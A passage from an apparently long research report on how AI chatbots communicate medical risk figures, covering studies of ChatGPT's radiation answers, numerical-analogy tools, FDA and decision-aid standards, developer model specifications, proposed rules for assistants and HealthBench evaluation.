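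Some of the preference may come from the order in which patients read the answers. About 85% of them used paper forms, which put the official text first for three questions and ChatGPT's answer first for breastfeeding and cancer treatment. ChatGPT led in satisfaction by 1.2 and 1.3 points on those two, compared with 0.1 to 0.9 on the others. One man found the official text on cancer treatment too simple, but wondered whether that was because he had just read a more detailed answer. Order can't explain all of the preference, since ChatGPT also did well on two of the questions where it came second.

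Length probably mattered as well. In their comments, patients called the official texts superficial 57 times and ChatGPT's answers 10 times, and ChatGPT's answer on cancer treatment was nine times as long as the official one. But its answer on breastfeeding was only about 1.5 times as long as the official text and still had one of the largest leads. Jankowski and colleagues suspect that an empathetic tone helped, but acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of tone from that of length or structure.

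### What the answers did with the numbers

Only one of the 24 answers in the expert study compared a dose with natural background radiation, and it came from the US National Cancer Institute's website. The institute's answer to whether radiation from CT is harmful put background radiation at about 3 mSv a year. It compared a low-dose chest scan of 1.5 mSv with six months of background radiation, and an ordinary chest scan of 7 mSv with two years (more exactly, 2.3 years). ChatGPT's answer to the same question called the dose "relatively low and usually considered safe for most individuals".

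None of ChatGPT's 12 answers gave a numerical chance of harm, while two of the official texts did. One of these, from the National Cancer Institute, put the lifetime risk from a child's CT scan at about one case of cancer per 10,000 scans. That figure looks low for children's scans in general, so a chatbot that copied it would probably have understated the risk. At 5% per sievert, the rate used in the earlier CT calculation, a typical head scan of 2 mSv gives a person of average sensitivity a 1 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer. Children are more sensitive than average, and there are more cases of cancer than deaths from it.

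The other official figure concerned interventional procedures, in which doctors use live X-ray images to guide instruments through the body. The International Atomic Energy Agency put the risk of skin injury at 1 in 10,000 for a typical dose, and mentioned a small increase in the chance of cancer without giving its size. ChatGPT listed six harms, including radiation sickness, cataracts and infertility, without a figure for any. Radiation sickness requires a high dose to most of the body, which a beam aimed at one area doesn't normally deliver, but in a list without numbers it looks about as likely as reddened skin. One woman commented that patients were better informed after reading ChatGPT's answer but also more anxious. Both patients and experts still rated ChatGPT's answer above the official text, so neither group seems to have minded the missing figures much.

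A 36-year-old with an undiagnosed illness asked whether their medical scans had exposed them to a lot of radiation. They had had a few CT scans, some X-rays, three nuclear stress tests (heart scans that use a radioactive tracer) and a combined scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. ChatGPT gave typical doses of 0.1 mSv for a chest X-ray, about 10 mSv for a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, and 5 to 15 mSv for a stress test. It used the word "safe" four times, but it didn't add up the doses, compare the total with anything or estimate the chance of cancer. It wrote that one CT scan is generally harmless but that exposure accumulates with repeated scans. Someone who has already had several scans can't tell from this answer whether to worry.

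The patient had supplied a dose-length product of 300 mGy·cm for the combined scan. This measurement combines the scanner's output with the length of body it covers. Multiplying it by about 0.015 gives a rough effective dose for a scan of the trunk, in this case 4.5 mSv. ChatGPT didn't use the measurement. The official text described it as extremely low by national standards but, like ChatGPT, didn't give a risk. It stated that the radiation used in medical imaging "has not been scientifically proven to cause any harm", which is weak reassurance when the studies are too small to detect the harm that the risk model predicts.

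ChatGPT could have given a better answer using the doses it listed. Three stress tests add 15 to 45 mSv and the combined scan adds 4.5 mSv. If "a few" CT scans means three of 10 mSv each, the total is roughly 50 to 80 mSv, or 17 to 27 years of natural background radiation. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, that dose would cause 25 to 40 extra cancer deaths among 10,000 people with the same history, about 2,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The true risk could be several times higher or lower. Some frightened patients won't want this much detail, but this patient had asked whether the exposure was a lot, and for the levels "in layman's terms".

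ChatGPT's answer to the patient ended with the assurance that imaging doses generally stay "within safe limits". According to the official text, there is no limit on how much imaging a patient can have, because doctors judge each scan by what the patient needs at the time. A patient who believes in a limit might refuse a useful scan for fear of exceeding it.

ChatGPT's answers about conception and breastfeeding were more cautious than the official texts. A woman asked how long to wait before trying to conceive after X-rays that had exposed her ovaries or her husband's testes. The official answer was that she didn't need to wait, because diagnostic doses are too small to affect fertility or a future pregnancy. ChatGPT's answer was to consult a professional. It also cited the International Commission on Radiological Protection as recommending a delay after "significant radiation doses", typically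 one to three months for women and two to three for men. The answer didn't mention that ordinary diagnostic X-rays give much smaller doses, so she would probably conclude that she should wait.

Experts rated their satisfaction with this answer at 3.2 on average, compared with 5.8 for the official text. Patients preferred this answer, and one wrote, "Convincing and seems to be based on trustworthy resources". Naming an authority may have made the answer more believable even though the advice didn't fit the question.

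The breastfeeding question was about contrast, a liquid doctors inject to make tissues show up on a scan, rather than radiation, but ChatGPT's answer had a similar fault. ChatGPT wrote that mothers are typically advised to stop breastfeeding for a short period, and mentioned "potential risks to the infant" without saying how large they were. The official text quoted guidelines from the American College of Radiology, which considers the contrast safe for mother and baby and lets a worried mother pause breastfeeding for 24 hours if she wishes. Patients found ChatGPT's answer more reassuring, by 5.5 to 4.5. They may have felt safer with a firm precaution than with a choice, but the study can't show whether that was the reason.

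ChatGPT wrote all these answers in 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current models would write. The gap between patients' trust and experts' judgement has more to do with readers than with models, and it may well persist with models newer than GPT-3.5.

### Other expert ratings of radiology answers

Newer models have scored well with radiologists, but the scores are less informative than they seem. *Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education* (Eminovic, Levita and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in September 2024 with 57 questions about CT and 64 about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Two radiologists rated each answer from 1 (very likely to mislead) to 5 (completely correct). For CT, ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.52, Gemini 4.44, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.40 and Mistral Large 2 4.25.

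The two radiologists barely agreed about which answers were good. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their scores are unrelated, was between 0.006 and 0.071 for CT. This is partly because most scores were high. If nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, two raters can usually be within a point of each other and still have a correlation near zero. The averages may therefore fairly indicate that the radiologists found few serious errors, but a single score is almost no evidence that one answer was better than another.

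Some errors were clear, such as Gemini's warning to a patient with a pacemaker about strong magnetic fields in a CT scanner. CT scanners have none, and Gemini had apparently confused CT with MRI. Other judgements are more debatable. Eminovic and colleagues quote, as an example of an accurate answer, Gemini's advice that a doctor might recommend discarding breast milk after an MRI scan with contrast. But that kind of contrast is also safe according to the American guidelines in the patient study, and the experts in the 2024 study had rated similar advice from ChatGPT below the official text.

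In *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education* (Einspänner, Schwab and colleagues, 2025), the raters in Magdeburg agreed much more closely than those in Berlin. The correlation was 0.66 for the two physicians and 0.83 for the two medical physicists. These figures describe the average of two raters. For a single rater, which is what the Berlin figures describe, they would be about 0.5 and 0.7, still far higher than in Berlin.

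The Magdeburg raters were also more critical. Their typical rating of GPT-4o's answers was "very good" or better for 66% of physics questions and 53% of medical ones. For GPT-3.5, the generation whose answers the waiting-room patients preferred to official texts, the figures were 23% and 17%.

One of the Magdeburg questions was "What is the risk of radiation during a CT scan?", but the ratings don't show whether any model answered with a number. Einspänner and colleagues prompted the models for understandable and empathetic answers, and the raters scored how much further clarification each answer needed. The researchers also asked every question five times and found that the answers were similar in meaning, with average similarity scores between 0.84 and 0.88 out of 1. Because this kind of score reflects the overall content of a text, two long answers would probably count as nearly identical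 if their only difference was that one put a risk at 1 in 2,000 and the other at 1 in 20,000.

Two other projects are closely related. *Talking risk*, a 2026 poster by Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy from the Australian health service Monash Health, addresses how well models communicate radiation exposure, but the published abstract contains no results. *Assessing Large Language Model Alignment Towards Radiological Myths and Misconceptions* examines whether models agree with popular beliefs about radiation, not whether they can explain a dose.

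### Programs that generate numerical analogies

Computer scientists had begun to automate comparisons for unfamiliar numbers before chatbots became popular, though mostly for money, areas and weights. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, called these comparisons "perspectives", meaning short sentences that restate a number through a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. People wrote these early examples by hand. In randomised experiments, perspectives helped readers recall numbers, estimate them and notice errors in them, according to a later review in Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*. These experiments tested understanding objectively, so they are better evidence than satisfaction ratings.

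A program that puts numbers in perspective has to choose what to compare them with, and researchers have tried several ways of choosing. In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) studied comparisons such as "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas". They paid people to estimate the sizes of American states, used the answers to judge which states were familiar, and trained a program to rank comparisons. Readers still benefited up to six weeks later. In the same year, Jessica Hullman and colleagues built a database of everyday objects and a ranking formula for weights, lengths and volumes. Their system could explain 28 pounds as about the weight of a microwave.

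A comparison needs to be relevant to the subject as well as familiar. Chaganty and Liang (2016), in *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?*, built a program that could combine several facts to explain a number. For example, it could describe $131 million as roughly the cost of paying everyone in Texas for the length of a lunch break. The problem users noticed most often was that the comparison didn't fit the number's context.

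Cao and colleagues therefore tested whether a program that reads the surrounding text does better, comparing three methods for amounts of money in American news articles. For $100 million, a fixed rule gave "about $0.30 per person in the United States", and a list compiled by paid volunteers gave the cost of a high-end private jet. The third method searched more than 10,000 reference amounts from Wikipedia for one that suited the article. It described a $100 million cut in military spending as 0.01% of the military budget, and the same sum in baseball salaries as 4% of the salaries of all teams.

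Participants acting as news editors liked the fixed rule about as much as the context-based method, and preferred both to the list. Preferences varied with the article and the participant, so offering all three worked best. The study doesn't show which method leaves readers better informed, because participants chose what they thought would help. But the success of such a simple rule is encouraging for risk communication, where the nearest equivalent is to give every risk as a number of people out of 10,000.

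Analogies can also replace a technical measure. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) compared treatment effects with familiar differences, such as the height difference between people of different ages. These analogies corrected readers' misperceptions roughly as well as more precise statistical statements did.

Language models made it possible to generate comparators without a prepared database. *Beyond Numbers* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2024) describes AnalogyMate, a design tool in which GPT-3.5 suggests familiar objects and their sizes. GPT-3.5 then checks its own figures, which can catch mistakes such as a swimming pool 0.2 metres deep. It made errors when it also did the calculations, so the researchers moved the arithmetic to ordinary software.

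Some errors still got through. One designer wanted to illustrate a ratio of 900,000 to 1 between Jeff Bezos's wealth and that of middle-class American families, and the tool generated a comparison between the height of the Himalayas and the height of one step. With an 18-centimetre step, that ratio is only about 49,000 to 1, so the analogy was wrong by a factor of 18. The designer still found it useful and said that accuracy is sometimes not a major concern for the audience. In a risk comparison, an error of that size would turn 5 deaths in 10,000 people into 90 in 10,000.

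Chen and colleagues tested eight of the tool's analogies on 80 people, who rated them higher than the bare numbers for making data understandable, conveying its scale and holding their attention. These ratings were the participants' own impressions. One analogy described 500,000 deaths from COVID-19 as about 100 times the number of passengers on a cruise ship. The comparison is vivid but, like a graph that shows only the people harmed, it leaves out the size of the population, so readers can't learn anyone's chance of dying from it.

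AnalogyMate's ranking method could also mislead people if it were used for risks. It scores each object for familiarity (partly by how often the word occurs in a collection of everyday English), concreteness, and similarity to the original subject, with weights that users can adjust, but it doesn't consider whether the object frightens or reassures people. For a radiation dose, "cigarette" and "banana" would probably score higher than "natural background radiation" on familiarity and concreteness, but the cigarette would add a reputation for killing people and the banana a misconception about potassium. This problem rarely arises when a program compares a country's area with that of Texas.

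Using separate software for the arithmetic removes one source of error, but a model may still misjudge which of two numbers is larger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models make mistakes when two numbers are in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Several smaller open models chose the larger number only 50% to 70% of the time (guessing would get 50%). Yet the researchers could read the correct order from the models' internal activity with more than 90% accuracy, so the models often contained information that their answers didn't reflect. Including this internal signal in training raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

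Dose comparisons often mix notation. Doses from bananas are given in microsieverts and doses from scans in millisieverts, and the same risk may be written as 0.05% in one source and 1 in 2,000 in another. The experiment didn't test units or leading models on such comparisons, but it is a good reason to convert both figures to the same unit before asking a model to compare them.

### Comparisons that chatbots volunteer

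There appears to be no published audit of the comparisons that chatbots make without being asked. The tests on radiation rated whole answers, and the research on analogies used programs designed to produce them. So nobody seems to know how often chatbots volunteer a comparison with background radiation, which figures they use, or whether they calculate correctly. It is less clear whether anyone has studied unrequested comparisons for alcohol, food, chemicals and air pollution.

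Any explanation of why a model uses one comparison rather than another is therefore conjecture. The simplest is that models repeat the comparisons that appear most often in their training data, which would favour background radiation for scans and cigarettes for alcohol. If so, they would also repeat popular errors, such as the one about bananas. But this can't be the whole explanation, because comparisons with background radiation were common on health websites long before 2023, and ChatGPT used none in its 12 printed answers.

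Another possibility is that training rewards reassurance. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters shared the tastes of the patients in the waiting rooms, they would have favoured long, kind and cautious answers, with or without a figure. That fits ChatGPT's tendency to call doses "safe", but showing that the ratings caused it would take an experiment with different raters.

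The topic and tone of a question may also affect the choice of comparison. Anxious wording made chatbots less likely to put a number on words such as "rare". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that a forecast's context could influence the phrases models used for the same numbers, and that supplying summary figures reduced this influence. A frightened patient could plausibly get a less alarming comparison than a curious student who asked about the same dose, but nobody has shown that this happens.

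Radiation is probably the easiest exposure to check. Background radiation is about 3 millisieverts a year, so anyone can convert a scan's effective dose to years of background radiation by dividing it by 3. A glass of wine and a day of city air have no common unit of dose, so a chatbot that compares either of them with cigarettes has to choose an outcome, such as cancer cases or deaths. Readers can't check the comparison unless the chatbot states which outcome it used.

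## What written standards require and what an assistant's rules should say

People who write drug advertisements, decision aids and health leaflets have rules for putting risks into numbers. AI developers have published rules for their models, but these mainly cover honesty, safety and whose instructions to follow. An assistant that answers questions about risk needs both kinds, because it could leave out the baseline risk without lying, or steer someone towards a choice while using correct denominators.

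### Rules for people who write about medicines

FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) is guidance for companies that advertise medicines to the American public. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, which uses "should" only for recommendations. They do have to follow the law behind it, which requires drug promotion to be truthful and not misleading, and to balance benefits and risks.

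The first recommendation is to report what happened in the control group, the people in a trial who did not take the new drug. In one of the FDA's invented examples, 68% of people who took Drug X with an older diabetes medicine had lower blood glucose. So did 33% of the people who took the older medicine alone, and a reader who saw only the 68% might credit all of it to Drug X.

If a company uses a relative figure, the FDA wants the absolute figures directly beside it and equally prominent. In its model sentence for a television advertisement, the drug cut the risk of stroke by 50%, and 1% of treated patients had a stroke, compared with 2% of the control group. This is much better than "halves your risk", but it leaves out how long the patients were followed. Preventing a stroke in 1 person in 100 within a year is a far larger benefit than doing so over ten years.

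Several other recommendations are about consistency. Companies should keep to one numerical format, give every frequency the same denominator, and use whole numbers unless rounding would hide a difference or distort a risk below 1%. They shouldn't switch between words and numbers, as one booklet does when it reports moderate relief in "the majority" of patients and complete relief in 19%. A graph should show everyone in the study as well as the people affected, which fits the results of the toothpaste and Slibitis experiments.

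The FDA also warns companies against playing down a serious harm because it is unlikely. For example, it would delete "only" from "only 2% of patients experienced bleeding that required hospitalization". The guidance has no advice on comparing a drug's risks with an unrelated hazard, but describing this bleeding as less likely than a car crash would probably go against the same warning.

The guidance has a large gap because it applies only to companies that choose to use numbers. If a company writes "some patients had serious bleeding", the guidance doesn't require it to give a denominator. An assistant following the same rules could comply by never giving a figure. ChatGPT and Gemini did roughly that in 2025 when researchers asked them what words like "rare" meant.

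The FDA prefers numbers, citing research that people estimate a drug's benefits and risks more accurately from numbers than from descriptions, and that they differ in how they interpret words such as "rare" and "common". But AgencyIQ's *FDA makes significant qualitative changes in its final guidance on quantitative information* quotes an April 2024 notice of a planned study, in which the FDA wrote that "it is not fully understood how consumers will interpret specific quantitative claims".

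The guidance also addresses only drug manufacturers, packers, distributors and their representatives. It might well cover a chatbot that a drug company runs to promote its own product, but it doesn't cover a general assistant that answers a question about the same drug.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) apply to leaflets, videos and websites that help patients choose between options, such as having an operation or waiting. Under the standards, writers should state which group the probabilities apply to, use the same time period and denominator for every option, and show advantages and disadvantages in equal detail. The standards therefore cover the time period, which the FDA's stroke sentence leaves out. The IPDAS collaboration also produced the 2013 guide on presenting quantitative information that the FDA cites for its advice on denominators.

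The German guideline on evidence-based health information applies more widely, to material that informs the public about health. Rebitschek and colleagues scored chatbots with ebmNucleus, a checklist drawn from this guideline. A writer who gives no figures loses many points on the checklist, so it doesn't share the gap in the FDA's guidance.

Both sets of standards suit a team that can search the evidence and test drafts on patients before publishing. An assistant has seconds to answer, and often only a short question to work from. It can still state the time period and the group of people a risk applies to, but it can't test its wording on anyone first.

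European food regulators have also addressed how to write about uncertainty for readers who want different amounts of detail. Hart and colleagues divide readers into "entry", "informed" and "technical" levels, and list eight ways a scientific assessment can express its uncertainty. These range from an unqualified conclusion to a full probability distribution, and one of them is an inconclusive assessment. Including the inconclusive option is useful because a writer who expects every assessment to end in a number will be tempted to supply one.

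### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

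The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that, by default, the model should not mislead anyone, either with intentional falsehoods or by "deliberately withholding information" that would make a real difference to what the user believes. The rule on withholding information covers many risk statements that are true but misleading. Someone who hears that the stroke tablet halves their risk would understand it quite differently after learning that the risk was 2 in 1,000 to begin with.

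The word "deliberately" causes a problem. ChatGPT probably dropped every percentage from its summary of the chemotherapy paper because it tends to write simply, and it would be odd to call that deliberate. The patient is just as badly informed either way. A rule for risk figures should therefore specify what the answer must contain, so that nobody has to judge whether an omission was deliberate.

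Developers and users could also override the 2025 rule with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". By the same logic, the honesty rule alone would not stop a clinic from telling its assistant to describe a treatment's effect only in relative terms, although OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead others may break its separate usage policies. OpenAI promised users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but it only encouraged outside developers to do the same.

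The new version seems to have kept this arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged and that users can still override the rules at their level. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Some of the new text is still relevant to risk comparisons. OpenAI wants the model to raise information or consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to act on its own guess about what the user will later prefer. If a model predicts that a patient who refuses a drug will regret it, it can explain what the drug does, but it shouldn't choose the comparison most likely to make the patient say yes.

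Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. Risk comparisons are often hard cases. For example, telling a frightened patient that a scan is like three years of natural radiation is true, kind and arguably helpful, but seeing what the patient may wrongly conclude from it takes some knowledge of the subject.

The new Spec also has a section on using what the model remembers about a user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that the model should weigh the usefulness of this information against the chance that it is outdated or misread, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. This affects which reference class an assistant should use. If a user mentioned last month that she is 34, the assistant can give the figure for women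 in their thirties and explain why it chose that group. If it has only guessed her age, it should ask, or give the figure for all adults and say that it has done so.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, comes closer to addressing true statements that mislead. The January 2026 version rules out white lies and false impressions intentionally created with technically true statements or selective framing. Giving a drug's benefit in relative terms and its harm in absolute terms is an example of selective framing. But this rule also depends on intention, so it has the same difficulty covering habits of style that mislead unintentionally.

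Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference probably matters little for risk figures, because an assistant needs to know how people read numbers under either approach. An honest person who has never seen the research might call a side effect "rare" without knowing that readers will take this to mean 10%.

Models also don't always follow these documents. KIberblick cites OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Before the October rewrite, OpenAI measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These figures cover every kind of behaviour, so a model could score well and still be bad at explaining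 risks.

### Five rules for an assistant

The standards and the experiments together support a short set of rules, though not all equally well.

| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Give the absolute risk first, with the baseline, the period and the group | Strong evidence that relative figures alone make effects seem larger; arithmetic for the rest |
| Use a comparator that matches, or none | Mostly judgement |
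| Put benefits and harms in the same form | Strong evidence that the form changes how large an effect seems |
| Name the source and describe its uncertainty | Judgement |
| Never use a comparison to settle whether a risk is acceptable | Judgement, with support from one small experiment |

The strongest argument for using absolute figures concerns persuasion. Akl and colleagues found that relative reductions persuade people more than absolute ones, but did not find that they clearly reduce understanding. An absolute risk applies to a particular group over a particular period, so the requirement to state both needs no experimental support. Putting the absolute figure first is a judgement, based on the guess that many people stop reading early.

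Some readers will find even this too much, and an extra number can make a risk harder to understand. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who also saw their risk from flu were less likely to work out how many people like them would die. That is a good reason to give fewer numbers, but not to give none. People who get no number will supply their own, as the heart patients who read only the word "rare" did, and it may be badly wrong.

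A better solution is to give two counts with the same denominator in the first sentence and leave the rest for later. Hart and colleagues separate their levels of detail for a similar reason. In 2025, OpenAI similarly advised its models to summarise the key points when explaining the side effects of their own actions, and to offer the details on request.

A comparator matches if it meets the conditions for a valid equivalence, such as the same outcome and period, even if it is a very different hazard. For example, a writer can express the risks of both smoking and radioactive caesium as a chance of dying of cancer. The 1988 ranking favours closely related hazards, but it is a guide to what worried residents will tolerate from a chemical company. Usually the best comparator is the baseline or the other treatment the patient could have.

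No experiment shows directly that a missing comparison is better than a bad one. In the Fukushima survey, however, all of the additions made people feel better informed, but most had no detectable effect on whether they answered correctly. Leaving out a poor comparison therefore probably sacrifices little except some user satisfaction, though developers who train models on users' ratings may be reluctant to give that up.

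Giving benefits and harms in the same form is easy to do and easy to check. But two extra cases of a rash and two extra strokes look identical as counts, so the answer also has to describe how serious each outcome is. The FDA's objection to "only 2%" also concerns severity.

The rule on sources and uncertainty has the least research behind it. Ranges made people more worried in one of the few experiments, and nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions. They are worth including because the user would otherwise believe the figure is more exact than it is. Naming a source can make poor advice more believable, as it may have done in ChatGPT's answer about conception. An assistant should name only the source the figure came from, and say who that source studied.

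Often there is no good figure, so the rule can't be "always give a number", which would encourage a model to invent one. If studies haven't settled the question, the assistant should say so and not just send the user to a doctor.

The last rule follows a division in European food law. Hart and colleagues explain that the food safety authority communicates its risk assessments, while the European Commission communicates decisions about what to do. When someone asks an assistant about their own health, the assistant can provide the assessment, but the person asking should make the decision.

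An assistant shouldn't use this as another excuse to hedge. If an expert panel recommends a screening test for people like the user, the assistant can say so and explain what the test is likely to do for them. But it can't argue that they should accept the test's risks because they already accept the risks of driving.

Public health workers could reasonably object that vivid comparisons save lives. If hearing that a bottle of wine equals ten cigarettes makes someone drink less, it may not matter that the comparison covers only cancer. In the vaccine trial, mentioning car deaths seemed to raise willingness slightly, and in a large country even a slight rise could mean a lot of people. But vivid comparisons work just as well for a bad cause, and a user who has asked for information can't tell whether the cause is good or bad.

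The objection is stronger when the user wants to be persuaded, as when a smoker who has already decided to quit asks for a comparison that will help them do it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec permitted most persuasion on request, and that seems right here too, as long as the numbers accurately reflect their sources.

A developer that adopts these rules also has to decide who can switch them off. A user should be able to ask for a single number, or for none. A company that builds on the model has a much weaker case for hiding the baseline, because its customers won't know that anything is missing. Companies should therefore have to follow the first and third rules, even if the other three are only defaults.

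### A question about a "rare" side effect

Suppose someone is about to start taking a fictional tablet that prevents migraines. The leaflet lists pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, as a rare side effect. They ask an assistant whether they should worry and how the risk compares with something from everyday life.

The evidence, also invented, is quite good. A study of 200,000 people who took the tablet for a year found 80 cases of pancreatitis, and there were 40 among 200,000 similar people who didn't take it. In a trial that also lasted a year, the tablet halved the number of migraine days for 50% of patients, and a dummy tablet did so for 30%. A poor answer might read like this:

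> Please don't worry! "Rare" means it almost never happens. You're more likely to be badly hurt driving to the pharmacy than to get pancreatitis from this tablet. The tablet also makes you 67% more likely to get real relief from your migraines.

The 67% is correct, since 50 divided by 30 is 1.67. But the benefit appears as a relative figure and the harm as a word, so the user can't compare them.

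The claim about driving depends on a period that the answer doesn't give. In the seatbelt experiment, the chance of a disabling injury on one trip without a seatbelt was 1 in 100,000. The tablet adds 20 cases of pancreatitis per 100,000 people a year, so the claim is false for a single drive, even an unbelted one. For someone who drove to the pharmacy unbelted every week for a year, it would be true. In neither case does it help the user decide about the tablet. A better answer would be:

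> If 10,000 people took this tablet for a year, about 4 would get pancreatitis and about 9,996 wouldn't. If none of them took it, about 2 would get pancreatitis, so the tablet probably adds about 2 cases. Pancreatitis is serious and usually means a stay in hospital. Severe stomach pain that doesn't go away needs urgent medical help. Your own risk may be higher if you have gallstones, drink heavily or have had pancreatitis before, so it's best to check with your doctor or pharmacist before you start if any of those apply. If all 10,000 people had migraines, the tablet would halve the number of migraine days for about 5,000 of them, and a dummy tablet would do that for about 3,000. Whether the tablet is worth taking depends partly on how much your migraines affect you. The pancreatitis figures come from a study of 400,000 people, half of whom took the tablet. The true number of extra cases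 is probably between 1 and 3 in 10,000, though the people who took it may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't account for.

The town is the everyday comparison. It gives the user something to picture without adding a second hazard, and it includes everyone at risk. Nobody has tested it against a comparison with driving, so choosing it is a judgement, but it follows the same idea as graphs that show the whole group.

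If the user still wants a comparison with a familiar danger, the assistant could mention that about 12 in 100,000 Americans died in motor vehicles in 2020. It would then have to explain that those were deaths, whereas the 20 in 100,000 are extra cases of an illness that most people survive. When the explanation is longer than the comparison, as it is here, the assistant should usually leave the comparison out.

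The better answer is also nearly five times as long as the poor one. For someone reading on a phone, the first paragraph and the warning about stomach pain would be enough, with an offer of the rest. The assistant should add the tablet's benefit next, because without it the user knows only the possible harms.

Someone who asks whether to worry may mostly want comfort. The assistant can comfort them honestly with the figure of 9,996, but it should not tell a white lie, which both OpenAI's 2025 rules and Anthropic's constitution forbid. Vagueness probably doesn't calm people either. The Dutch women who read about hormone treatment without any probabilities rated its risk higher than those who saw the probabilities. A few people would prefer not to know, and if the user says so, the assistant should leave out the figures but keep the warning about symptoms.

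The assistant may have only the leaflet to work from. If the leaflet is European, "rare" should mean between 1 and 10 people in 10,000. The assistant can give that figure, but it should add that the leaflet doesn't show how many of those people would have had pancreatitis anyway. If the word comes from a website that doesn't define it, the assistant has no number to give and should say that "rare" could mean almost anything.

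## How to test an assistant's risk comparisons

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of how language models answer health questions. It covers much of what makes a medical answer good, but it seems to include little about how the answer conveys the size of a risk. To test that, evaluators need to check separately the numbers, how the answer changes when the question changes, and what readers believe after reading it.

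### What HealthBench measures

In HealthBench, the model under test writes the next reply in each of 5,000 realistic conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 doctors wrote HealthBench's 48,562 marking criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries, quotes one that adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

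Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. If the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a reply meets the first and last, it scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If it also recommends the double dose of warfarin, its score drops to 13%.

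HealthBench's criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, and following instructions. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), accuracy includes signalling uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, and an answer can lose marks for completeness if it leaves out key risks.

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations started by health professionals. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

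| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (the difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several doctors agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 |

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends the Professional version. When that version came out, doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

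These scores barely measure how well an assistant presents risk figures. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) groups HealthBench criteria into 29 recurring principles, such as not inventing clinical details and asking for missing information. None of the 29 mentions absolute risk, a baseline or a fair comparison. The closest is "The answer indicates the risk of the recommended medication", which an assistant could satisfy without giving a number, by writing that a drug "can rarely cause bleeding". Another principle discourages excessive detail, and a grader might use it to mark an answer down for including a baseline.

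The list comes only from tasks involving health data, one of HealthBench's seven themes, and merging criteria loses their details. Some of the 48,562 criteria probably require a number, but a model could apparently meet most of them without giving one.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar gap in medical tests of language models generally. Few of these tests cover how large a treatment's effect is. Of 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, they judged only 180 (3.9%) to be potentially reusable tests that focus on treatment. They also traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or similar document. A model can follow a guideline that recommends a drug even if it can't correctly estimate how many people the drug helps.

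### Checking a comparison against its sources

A test of faithfulness can work through each comparison in five steps.

1. Write down the outcome, group, period, exposure and number for each side, and leave a blank for anything the answer doesn't give.
2. Look up both sides in sources chosen before the test, and note the range of defensible values.
3. Convert both sides to the same unit and recalculate the ratio.
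4. Divide the answer's ratio by the recalculated one.
5. Flag every blank and every mismatch between the two sides, even if the numbers are right.

Suppose an assistant writes that "a 10 mSv CT is like a few months of background radiation". The first two steps give this record.

| | The scan | Background radiation |
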